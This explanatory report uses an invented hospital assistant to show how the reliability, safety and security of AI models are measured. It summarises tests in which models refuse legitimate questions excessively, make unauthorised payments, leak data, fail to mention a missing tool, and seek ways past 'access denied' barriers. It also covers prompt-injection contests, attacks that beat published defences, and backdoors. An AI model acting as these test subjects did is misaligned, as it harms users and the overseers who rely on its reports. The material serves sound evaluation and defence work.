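### What engineers rely on instead

For complex aircraft systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible and recommends development assurance, in which engineers write down every requirement, check that the requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. They do this more rigorously where a failure would be more severe. The FAA also rules out any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. DO-178C, the industry's standard for airborne software, does not assign failure rates to software.

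Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that good practice falls far short of establishing a one-in-a-billion failure rate. Daniels and Tudor reply that the practice has worked. By 2021, about 27,000 commercial jets were in service, and nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft on a passenger flight to software that met the standard but failed to implement its requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software did what its requirements specified, but those requirements were unsafe. This record is good evidence for the practice, but engineers could collect it only after the aircraft had flown, as Littlewood and Strigini said they would have to. Tudor's company sells verification tools of the kind he and Daniels recommend in their paper.

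Development assurance is hard to apply to language models. An aviation engineer can trace a requirement to particular lines of code, but nobody can identify which of a language model's parameters make it recommend taking methotrexate weekly.

Engineers can instead design the wider system so that the software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants need separate protection as well. IEC advises plant designers to avoid needing a SIL 4 function by making the process inherently safer or adding other layers of protection. The hospital could add a short conventional program that rejects any methotrexate order for more than one dose a week. Engineers could test that program far more thoroughly than they could test the language model.

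### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and match real use, and that the system stays the same. Daniels and Tudor argue that even ordinary software often violates these assumptions. For example, a program with a faulty counter might work 65,535 times in a row and fail on the next run.

Related questions are a common problem when testing language models. Suppose that the hospital's 3,000 test questions cover 300 drugs, with ten wordings for each. If the assistant either knows a drug's dose or doesn't, all ten wordings pass or fail together. The testers then have 300 independent results, and the upper limit after a clean run is 1%, not 0.1%. When results are related less strongly, statisticians divide the number of tests by

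1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of questions in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5. The 3,000 questions are then worth about 545, and the limit is 0.55%.

Testers can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, because every result is the same. The cautious choice is to count drugs instead of questions. Running each question several times creates the same difficulty, because five runs of 600 questions are not 3,000 independent tests. Adding drugs helps the hospital bound the failure rate more than adding wordings or runs does.

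Agents complicate the calculation because each task has many steps. If an agent takes 20 steps and each fails independently with probability 0.001, it fails on

1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 0.02,

or 2% of tasks. To fail on only 1 task in 1,000, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 20,000 per step. In practice the steps are not independent. An agent that opens the wrong patient's record at step two may get everything after it wrong, or it may notice the mistake and recover. Testers should therefore count whole tasks. If 150 tasks produce 3,000 clean steps, the upper limit is 3/150, or 2% of tasks. Tasks can also affect one another if the agent remembers earlier work.

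The limit also applies only to the mix of questions in the test. If 5% of the 3,000 questions concern children, that is only 150 questions, and even if the model fails none of them, its failure rate on such questions could be as high as 2%. A hospital that wants the same assurance for children as for everyone else needs 3,000 questions about children.

Daniels and Tudor point out that a reliability claim covers only the version the testers tried. If the hospital spent 15 months collecting drafts from real use, the supplier might well replace the model before the count was complete.

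### Testing where failures cluster

Testers can do better than random sampling if they know where failures are likely. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried this with school arithmetic problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* ("five nines" means 99.999% success). They filled in names and numbers in nine templates to make about 100,000 versions of each. They then tested three small models, counting a failure when a model's majority answer over several attempts was wrong.

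The failures were heavily concentrated on particular numbers in the problems. One template asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue, and about 82% of the failures on it by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On a problem about sugar and water, 86% of the failures by Qwen2.5-Math came when the recipe called for one part water. In an example that Kim and colleagues show, the model unnecessarily converted a cup of water into teaspoons.

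Kim and colleagues used this pattern to reduce the number of tests through importance sampling, which tests failure-prone inputs more often and then corrects for having done so. The steps are:

1. Draw questions with every value equally likely, and record the failures.
2. Make the values that appear in failures more likely, and draw again. Kim and colleagues did this for ten rounds, moving a tenth of the way towards the pattern of failures each time.
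3. Mix the result with some of the original distribution, so that every question still has a reasonable chance of selection.
4. Draw the final sample. Give each failure a weight equal to the question's original probability divided by its new probability, add up the weights, and divide by the number of questions.

Suppose that 1% of questions to the hospital's assistant concern one troublesome drug, and that it fails on 5% of those and 0.01% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is about 0.06%. A random sample of 10,000 questions would include only 100 about the drug and produce about six failures. If the testers instead take half of the sample from questions about the drug, they can expect 250 failures there, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Among the other 5,000 questions they can expect half a failure on average, with a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The estimate is

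(250 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 1.98) / 10,000 ≈ 0.0006,

which is the correct rate. To get an equally precise estimate from random sampling, the testers would need about 29,000 questions. The saving is only threefold because of the scattered failures on other drugs. If the assistant never failed on those, it would be about fiftyfold.

The savings in the study varied in the same way. The largest was for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where random sampling needed 156 times as many runs for the same precision. That result used the majority of 16 answers. With the majority of four, random sampling needed only 1.06 times as many runs for the same model and template. Most savings were more than twofold, but some templates showed almost no saving.

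Voting removes occasional slips and leaves the questions that a model consistently gets wrong. The hospital's assistant answers each question once, so its failures would probably be more scattered. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be less effective without voting.

The method is also harder to apply to hospital questions. Each template has a few gaps, a known list of values for each gap, and an answer that a program can calculate. Nurses' questions have no such structure, so testers can't calculate the weights. The study also left out larger models, whose failures may be rarer or less concentrated. If a model fails once in 100,000 questions, ten rounds of 1,000 questions will contain no failures about 90% of the time, leaving the method no failures to learn from.

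It could still work for the dose questions in the hospital's test, which can follow a template with gaps for the drug and the patient's age, weight and kidney function. If engineers found a cluster there, they would also know what to fix, although they would have to measure the failure rate again after fixing it.

### Error bars and earlier evidence

Reports of benchmark scores often give only a percentage. In 2024 Miller, in a report for Anthropic, argued that researchers should treat the questions in a benchmark as a sample and add error bars to the score. The usual 95% error bar is

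±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of correct answers. A model that gets 90% of 1,000 questions right therefore scores 90%, give or take 1.9 percentage points. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, Miller also recommended adjusting for related questions and comparing two models question by question. The second step can help a lot. Suppose that one model gets 910 questions right and another gets 900, and that they differ on only 30 questions. The error bar on the difference is about 2.6 points if testers treat the scores as unrelated, but only 1.1 if they compare the answers in pairs.

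This formula fails for very reliable systems. If the assistant passes every test, p is 1 and the error bar is zero, as if the testers had shown that it never fails. In that case, they should use the rule of three instead.

Unlike these methods, Bayesian methods use what the hospital already knows, such as how an earlier version performed. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible success rates, and updates it with the test results. A common prior is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b). After C successes and F failures, it becomes Beta(a + C, b + F), so earlier evidence has the same effect as extra tests. The assessor can then calculate the probability of completing any given number of future tasks without a failure.

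Suppose that the new version of the assistant passes 3,000 tests without a failure. The probability that it will also get through the next day's 2,000 questions depends on the prior:

| Evidence before the test | Probability of a day without failure |
|---|---|
| None (every success rate equally likely) | 60% |
| 10,000 answers from the earlier version, no failures | 87% |
| 5,000 answers from the earlier version, 5 failures | 26% |

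The last two rows assume that the old evidence applies fully to the new version, which the hospital would have to justify.

HiBayES, a Bayesian method for evaluating language models, groups related tasks so that results on one inform the estimate for another. It uses a single prior that contains no earlier knowledge. HIP-LLM, the method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, has a similar structure but allows a range of priors and gives the lowest and highest results they produce. In one of their examples, an assessor believes that a model succeeds on 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks, as strongly as if the belief came from 30 to 100 observations. HIP-LLM calculates results for the whole range, so the assessor doesn't have to choose one number. Unlike Miller's method and HiBayES, it also weights each kind of task by its share of actual use and predicts the chance of a run of future tasks without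 failure.

Grouping tasks helps when data are scarce, but it can mislead. If the hospital grouped dose questions for adults and children, good results for adults could raise the estimate for children. The size of this risk depends on how similar the tasks are. In the data that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use, GPT-4o got 91% of questions right on one reading test and 55% on another in the same group.

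Their demonstration also provides little evidence about rare failures. Its four models succeeded on 42% to 91% of coding and reading tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. At the failure rates a hospital would accept, the data contain few or no failures, and the prior influences the result much more. The hospital should therefore have its assessors write down their range of priors, with reasons, before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise a manager who wants to approve the assistant could pick whichever prior gives 87%.

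## Testing for safety

The invented hospital will accept at most 1 dangerous draft order in 10,000. A supplier might respond with a high safety score that doesn't measure draft orders at all, because "safety" in reports on language models often means refusing to help people do harm. An assistant could refuse every request for help with a poisoning and still draft a dangerous daily dose of methotrexate, because an ordinary arthritis order gives it no reason to refuse.

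OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model in July 2026, show that a low rate of harmful replies is a poor guide to how safely a model carries out tasks. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its published account of how it tested the model, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in 100,000 of Sol's replies would break its harassment policy. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave results for office work such as handling email and sales records. In 18.8% of those tests, Sol caused harm that nobody had asked for, such as an unauthorised payment or a leak of private data. The office tasks contained deliberate traps, so the sizes of the two rates are not comparable.

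### How a refusal test works

Testers choose a list of forbidden subjects, such as fraud, weapons and self-harm, and collect requests on each. They send the requests to the model, have a judge model label the replies, and report the share of replies that break the policy. OpenAI's original requests became too easy for its models, so it now uses harder ones based on real conversations that earlier models handled badly.

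The definition of a pass has also changed. With GPT-5, OpenAI began judging whether a reply is safe instead of whether it is a refusal, an approach it calls "safe completions". If someone asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, the model can say which ones to keep apart without explaining how to produce the gas in quantity. GPT-5 was much more helpful than an earlier model trained to refuse, and its remaining failures were less severe.

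A low safety score can result from flawed test questions. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the new model scored 86.8% on hateful content, down from 94.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate objectionable text, a use its policies allow.

Like a reliability claim, a refusal score holds only for the version and configuration tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test in which testers asked the model for help evading biosecurity screening. An early variant rarely refused when OpenAI switched off the filters around the model. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every time. Variants with the full production safeguards had always refused. A supplier who quotes a refusal score should therefore say which filters were on.

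### Reading violations and over-refusals together

A model could avoid every violation by refusing everything, so testers also send harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a doctor treating an overdose needs to know how much paracetamol is toxic. The over-refusal rate is the share of these requests that the model refuses.

Some models improve on both rates, while others improve on one and get worse on the other. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless replies to harmful requests while having one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

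The choice between two such models depends on how often each kind of request arrives. Suppose that staff at the invented hospital ask 40 legitimate questions a day about toxic doses, and that one person a year asks intending to hurt somebody. A cautious model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 10% of legitimate ones, and a permissive model refuses 90% and 1%. The cautious model would refuse 1,460 legitimate questions a year and the permissive one 146. The cautious model would also stop one extra harmful request about every 11 years, from a person who could probably look up the dose in the drug list. The hospital should choose the permissive model. A company running a public chatbot might reasonably choose the cautious one.

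Testers need to measure both rates on the whole system, because filters can block requests that the model would have answered. Anthropic found very low over-refusal in Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 on subjects such as user wellbeing and bias. Yet *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from June 2026, reports that the testing company Vals AI saw Fable 5 refuse nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35%. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over in the middle of a task, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. A tester who read only the answers could have credited them to the wrong model. Anthropic has since reduced false alarms in Fable 5.1, though its filters are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

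Safety depends on a model's instructions as well as its filters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the instructions on claude.ai, its chat service. A hospital that builds a product on either model writes its own instructions, so it can't assume it has the same protection.

### From a percentage to a count

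A tiny violation rate can still produce many violations. Kim and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that 99.9441% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's replies broke no rule. The other 0.0559% amounts to 559 violations per million queries.

In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company describes how it estimates such rates before releasing a model. It takes a broadly representative sample of real conversations with an older model, has the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labels the results automatically. Its estimates for harassment were:

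| Model | Released | Replies that break the policy | Violations per million replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 0.0466% | 466 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.056% | 560 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.0086% | 86 |

The apparent sixfold improvement in July probably reflects a change in measurement. OpenAI had altered its method considerably and warned against comparing the new results with the April estimates. When it applied the new method to both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted about the same overall level of violations, with no significant change for harassment. Forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%.

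To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and compared the results with what the model had written. The two typically differed by a factor of 1.2. This supports the simulation, but it doesn't show that the labels are right. Wrongly flagging 1 good reply in 10,000 would add 100 violations per million, more than Sol's entire estimate. The estimates also leave out OpenAI's other safeguards, so users should see fewer violations than estimated.

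Failure rates are far higher on harder questions. GPT-5.5 broke the harassment policy on 17.8% of OpenAI's difficult prompts, more than 300 times its rate in typical conversations. *A Safety Report*, an academic comparison, gives GPT-5.2 an average safe rate of 91.59% on standard safety benchmarks, which would mean about 84,000 failures per million. Hard questions are useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses, but only the rate in typical conversations can predict how many violations users will see. That prediction applies only to ChatGPT's users, whose requests are very different from those of nurses on a ward.

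### Asking the same question a hundred times

Most refusal tests send each request only a few times, so they can miss a model that usually refuses but occasionally complies. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts a method from electronics, where engineers use heat and vibration to expose hidden faults sooner. For a language model, this means repeating each request many times and varying conditions such as the temperature setting.

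As in the rule of three, Broadwater treats each reply as an independent trial that fails with probability p, so the expected number of failures in Q similar queries is Q × p. A model that complies with a particular harmful request 5% of the time has an 86% chance (0.95^3) of passing three trials in a row, but a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of passing 100 in a row.

The study used 90 requests, five from each of 18 risk categories in AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. Four models answered each request three times at temperature zero, as in an ordinary benchmark, and then 100 times. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B looked almost equal in the short test, with scores of 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. In the long test they separated, by an amount that depended on what counted as a failure:

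| Definition of failure | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply | 1.3% | 5.4% | 4.2 |
| Harmful reply or no explicit refusal | 1.7% | 19.5% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 7.8% | 19.5% | 2.5 |

The number of repeats cannot explain the whole gap between the short and long tests. Averaging 100 replies instead of three makes a score more precise, but there is no reason for it to fall. Broadwater's scoring gives 1 point for a safe reply, half a point for one that lacks an explicit refusal, and nothing for the rest. Applied to the long test, it gives Gemma

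0.805 × 1 + 0.141 × 0.5 ≈ 0.876,

well below the 0.978 from the short test. With 270 replies in the short test, chance is an unlikely explanation, so the two tests probably differed in some other way. The study is therefore better evidence that the two models differ than that a short test hides the difference.

The results also depend on the judge's rules, which required it to fail any reply to a harmful request that didn't explicitly refuse, even if the content was harmless. It would therefore fail many of the safe completions that OpenAI now trains its models to give. Such replies make up almost three-quarters of Gemma's failures. Broadwater checked only 100 of the 72,620 labels by hand, and recommends checking these borderline cases further.

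Repeating each request many times costs little. At the prices in the study, testing 225 requests 50 times each would cost about $0.95 per model, compared with $0.06 for three times each, and the estimates settled after 20 to 50 replies per request. Testers should also try more than one temperature. GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to 3% at 0.8, so temperature zero, which most benchmarks use, was the worst setting tried for this model.

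### Harm during legitimate work

Refusal rates are no help when the request is legitimate. To test for harm in this case, testers give the model an honest task with a safe way to complete it, add opportunities for mistakes, and record what it does. The traps in OpenAI's office tests included ambiguous instructions, files that were easy to confuse and complicated permissions. The company ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model must ask the user for approval:

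| Harm | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without the policy | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any, with the policy | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction, without the policy | 24.6% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transaction, with the policy | 4.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data leak, without the policy | 9.6% | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Data leak, with the policy | 4.6% | 8.8% | 4.5% |

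Sol is more capable than Terra, a cheaper model in the same family, but did more harm. The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by four-fifths, while Astra's data leaks stayed about the same. A hospital that recorded Sol's results with the policy but left the policy out of its own instructions would greatly understate the danger.

Several of OpenAI's other tests have close parallels in a hospital. In one, the model receives a task that needs a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as Astra. A hospital assistant could similarly lose access to the drug list and give a dose without saying so. In another test, the model meets a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In a third, agents had to undo their own changes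 to files that a user was also editing. GPT-5.5 preserved the user's work only 57% of the time. In a hospital, an assistant told to withdraw its own draft orders might also delete a doctor's.

### Medical benchmarks

HealthBench, OpenAI's main medical test, consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own marking scheme. A newer version, HealthBench Professional, covers the work of clinicians. Scores on it have risen quickly, from 46.2 out of 100 for GPT-5 to 51.8 for GPT-5.5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra.

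These scores are not rates of safe answers. A reply can lose marks by leaving out something useful as well as by giving dangerous advice, so Astra's 64.7 doesn't mean that 35% of its answers would hurt someone. Longer replies also tend to collect more marks. OpenAI corrects for this on HealthBench Professional by deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra averaged 3,185 characters and 68.2 points, so its adjusted score is

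68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000)/500 ≈ 64.7.

The adjustment reverses a ranking on the original HealthBench, which has a larger deduction. GPT-5.1 scores 64.2 to Sol's 55.6 before the adjustment, and 50.9 to Sol's 57.0 after it. GPT-5.1's replies were more than twice as long, and a busy nurse might not finish reading them.

A model's average score can rise even as it gets worse at handling some situations. GPT-5.4 outscored GPT-5.2 on HealthBench Consensus, another version of the test, by 96.6% to 94.5%. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 asked for further information much less often and was weaker when important facts might be missing. In the invented hospital, a doctor might ask for a dose without mentioning that the patient's kidneys are failing. A model that answers without asking for more information may do badly on that question even if it does well on most others.

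Results on factual errors also depend on whether testers count individual claims or whole replies. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had reported a mistake by an earlier model. Its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each reply. The hospital should count whole replies, since one wrong claim about a dose can injure a patient.

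### From a good answer to a good decision

A benchmark question contains whatever information its author put in, and the test ends when the model replies. On a ward, somebody has to supply the facts, understand the answer and act on it. Suppose that the invented assistant gives the right dose 95% of the time when it has all the facts, but only 40% of the time when one is missing. Staff leave out an important fact in 20% of requests, and the assistant asks for it in half of those cases. It then has all the facts for 90% of requests, and the share of right answers is

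0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895.

If staff act correctly on 97% of the right answers, patients get the right dose because of the assistant about 87% of the time, rather than 95%. Staff can also notice a wrong dose and correct it. The hospital can't tell from the benchmark score alone whether staff correct more errors than they introduce.

Tests can come closer to real use by simulating users. In OpenAI's tests on mental health, a simulated person keeps up a long and deliberately difficult conversation, and a judge checks every reply. On self-harm, 93.7% of GPT-5.5's replies were safe, down from 97.7% for GPT-5.4, although the two were almost equal on general mental health. The test can reveal problems that appear only after many messages, but it can't show what a real person in distress would say or what they would do afterwards.

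### Testing the invented assistant

For the refusal test, the hospital could write 50 requests that no staff member should make, such as how to give a fatal dose without anyone noticing, and 200 legitimate questions about overdoses and dangerous drugs. It would send each one 20 times to the complete system, including its real instructions and filters. The results would show how often the assistant helps with plainly malicious requests and how often it refuses legitimate questions. The test would not measure how often the assistant gives wrong doses in ordinary orders, and it would provide little evidence about attackers who disguise their requests, which is a matter for security testing.

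To find wrong doses, the hospital can run past order requests through the assistant and have pharmacists grade the errors in its drafts by severity. It should keep the requests as staff wrote them, including those with missing facts, and add cases in which the drug list is unavailable. This test can show how often the assistant drafts a dangerous order from requests like those in the records, but not whether patients would be safer, because that also depends on what pharmacists catch and how many mistakes doctors make without the assistant.

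A randomised trial can answer that question. For each order, chance would decide whether the doctor uses the assistant, and reviewers who don't know which orders it drafted would count the harmful errors that get past the pharmacist. Let p1 be the error rate without the assistant and p2 the rate with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

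n = 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

orders. If 1% of orders now contain a harmful error and the assistant halves that, each group needs about 4,700 orders. At 100 orders a day, the trial would take three months. It would need longer if the hospital assigned whole wards instead of single orders, because errors on the same ward tend to be related.

The same trial could not show whether the assistant reduces deadly errors. If these occur in 1 order in 10,000 and the assistant halves them, detecting the difference would take about 470,000 orders in each group and 26 years. For these errors, the hospital has to rely on replayed cases, a measured catch rate for its pharmacists, and simple safeguards such as a program that blocks daily methotrexate orders.

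## Testing for security

The invented hospital can estimate reliability and safety from requests that staff make in good faith, because next month's requests will mostly resemble last month's. An attacker, however, will send whatever requests make the model fail, so a failure rate over ordinary use does not measure security. Even a failure rate over attacks is easy to misread.

OpenAI published results for its model GPT-6 Sol in October 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 97.13% of attempts to control it through outside content such as web pages. If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker who tried 24 times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once (0.9713^24 ≈ 0.50). If instead a few attacks always worked, an attacker who found one could use it against every hospital with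 the same assistant.

### Who attacks, how, and for what

Security testers begin with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, through which channel, what they want, and what they know and can do. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks sorts them partly by aim: to stop a system working, to make it produce wrong results, to extract private information, or to get round its limits on misuse. For the invented hospital, a threat model might include these attackers:

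| Attacker | Channel | Aim | Knowledge and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient seeking opioids | Medication list brought to the ward | Add a drug to an order | Knows that an AI system reads the list; has a few attempts |
| Criminal group | Referral letters sent to the hospital | Copy patients' records | Has practised on the same product elsewhere; has many attempts |
| Curious employee | Questions typed into the assistant | Read a neighbour's record | Has a staff account; has many attempts |
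| Intruder at a supplier | Updates to the model or the drug list | Change doses | Can alter files before they reach the hospital |

The hospital should also write down which attackers it has left out. For example, somebody with an administrator's password for the ordering software could change orders directly, and no test of the assistant would help with that.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can inspect a model's internals, those who see the probabilities it assigns to its outputs, and those who see only the outputs. Following an old convention in security, it assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power.

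This pessimism may be justified even for a patient with a doctored medication list, because attackers can practise elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model that the company trained to attack other models. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI-run vending machine in its office and let it try attacks on a close simulation. The resulting attack then worked on the real machine, where it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order. A patient who gets one attempt on the ward could similarly bring a document that somebody else had refined over thousands of attempts on a copy of the assistant.

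### Why models obey text they should only read

Prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in what it reads, differs from a jailbreak, in which users themselves try to get round the developer's rules. The victim of a prompt injection is often the user, who may never see the hidden instructions.

The weakness arises because the hospital's instructions, the doctor's request and the patient's medication list all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts what should come next. Developers can put labels around the medication list and train the model to give it less authority. But the labels are also tokens, and nothing in the computation guarantees that the model will treat the list as it was trained to.

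The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that developers can fully fix prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, compares the two attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form on a website, and a badly written site runs them. Web developers solved the problem by sending commands and data to the database separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the same way.

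Instead, he recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can trick it into misusing. Developers should then reduce the chance of an attack and limit its consequences. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

This argument applies to current models. A future design might keep instructions and data apart, and current models may differ in how easy they are to attack. But the companies that sell them don't claim to have solved the problem. In describing how it protects its Atlas browser, OpenAI calls prompt injection a long-term challenge and compares it to online scams, which keep changing as people learn to recognise them.

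### Leaks, poisoned data and suppliers

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks to applications built on language models. The next three are disclosure of sensitive information, supply-chain weaknesses, and poisoned data or models.

Sensitive information often leaks through prompt injection. Cross cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything. Anthropic warns that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act on a user's behalf. To test for leaks, the hypothetical hospital could add fictitious patients with unusual names to a copy of its records. Testers would then use accounts that shouldn't have access to these records to try to obtain the patients' details, and a program would search every answer and outgoing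 message for the names.

Poisoning means corrupting the data that a system learns from or consults. For the hospital, the drug list is an easier target than the training data. If an intruder changed one maximum dose, the assistant would repeat the wrong figure to everyone who asked, and would still pass any test that used the same list as the answer key. A simple precaution is to compare each new version of the list with the last and have a pharmacist approve every changed dose.

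Poisoned training data is harder to detect. It can create a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular phrase appears in its input. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the phrase. A hospital that buys a finished model can't inspect the training data, so it has to rely on the supplier's controls and on limiting what the model can do.

Supply-chain risk covers everything the hospital gets from others, including the model, the software that connects it to the records, and the drug list. The hospital should record which version of each it uses, check that files come from the real supplier, and repeat its security tests after every update, because even a legitimate update can weaken a system. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that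 OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 contains comparable regressions.

A system can also be insecure without any of these weaknesses. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts. A customer who isn't entitled to the refund may be able to exploit this just by asking again.

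### One attempt and many

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before real attackers do. OpenAI points out that human red teamers tend to find more varied problems, while automated ones can try far more variations of an attack.

The security company Gray Swan ran a public prompt injection contest with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the same inbox. The attacker must make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack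 counted only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no sign of the attack.

Attacks succeeded against all 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably more resistant. These rates depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, look at the result, and submit it for scoring only if it seemed promising. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted.

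Successful attacks also rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model. The increase would have slowed if attackers had been running out of ideas, so the contest gives no reason to think that any model would have become safe after more attempts.

Gray Swan has since built a benchmark from attacks in its contests. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts:

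| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's failures were concentrated in tasks where the agent operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard, with a figure of 4.1% at 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for other tool use. A buyer should check the result for the kind of agent it plans to use, if the supplier publishes one.

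These results are impressive, but contest participants wrote the attacks for other models. Anthropic leaves those models out of the benchmark, explaining that they do worse on it because participants tailored attacks to them. The benchmark thus measures resistance to existing attacks. The results also apply to only one version of the model, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its replacement two months later.

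### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks tests a defence less well than an attacker who can study it. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Their automated attackers repeatedly tried an attack, measured how close it came to succeeding, and used the result to write a better one. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. The adapted attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences.

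Three of the defences were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools such as email and meet hidden instructions in what the tools return:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adapted attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
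| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Filters that scan text for signs of an attack did little better. Nasr and colleagues tried four, and adapted attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. A filter is usually another machine-learning model, so an attacker can search for text that misleads it too. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office messages, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text.

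Fixed tests mislead because developers often design a defence around known attacks. The defence learns to recognise those attacks and passes a test made of similar ones, but a real attacker has every reason to try something else. In ordinary machine learning, a model that handles only familiar cases is still useful for those cases, whereas an attacker may need only one unfamiliar case to get past a defence.

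Nasr and colleagues chose not to measure how much effort each break required. Some of their attackers could see a filter's confidence score, but a patient with a doctored medication list could not see it. Their results therefore show that the defences can be broken, but not how often they would fail on a ward. Knowing the design of a defence that runs the agent twice and compares its actions raised attackers' success rate from 76% to 95%.

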